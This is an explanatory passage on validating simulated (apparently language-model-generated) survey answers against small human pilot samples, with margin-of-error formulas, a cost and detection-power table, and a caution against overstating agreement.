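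Some attitudes may also have no method of measurement that everyone would accept. A researcher could then study the model's answers for their own sake, but Ludwig and colleagues point out that the conclusions would change with every new model or prompt. If 60% of the combinations of model and prompt showed a positive relationship and 40% showed a negative one, it would be unclear what anyone had learned about people.

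### What a pilot sample buys

A pilot sample of 100 randomly chosen people in each town is enough to tell the two towns apart, because shares of about 30% and 60% on the night bus question differ by far too much to be due to chance.

The 95% margin for a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is largest at 50%. The table uses that value, and the cost assumes $5 per person, as before. Its last two rows give the probability that the pilot's interval excludes a simulated share that is wrong by 5 or 10 points.

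| People | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,067 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin, in points | ±13.9 | ±9.8 | ±6.9 | ±4.9 | ±3.0 |
| Cost | $250 | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,335 |
| Detects an error of 5 points | 11% | 17% | 29% | 52% | 90% |
| Detects an error of 10 points | 29% | 52% | 81% | 98% | over 99% |

A pilot of 100 people can expose a large error in a simulation, but it provides only weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. Suppose a simulation predicts that 60% of people will give a certain answer. If 40 of the 100 people in the pilot give that answer, the simulation is almost certainly wrong. If 55 do, the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the simulation may be right or may be 15 points too high. Reporting that the pilot "agreed with" the simulation would hide this uncertainty.

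Narrowing the margin of error from about 10 points to 3 requires surveying more than ten times as many people, and a human survey of that size is enough on its own to answer the question. A company that can accept a 10-point margin needs to survey only the 100 people.

The cost per question falls if the same people answer many questions. Asking 100 people 20 questions provides 20 tests of the simulation, but any comparison must allow for the pilot's sampling error. Even a perfect simulation would differ from the answers of 100 people by about 4 points on average. If the root-mean-square difference over the 20 questions is 9 points and the standard error of each human share is 5 points, the simulation's typical error is about √(9² − 5²) = 7.5 points.

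A group with only about ten members in a pilot of 100 still has a margin of error of roughly 31 points. To know the group's share to within 10 points, the company would have to question about 100 people from that group.
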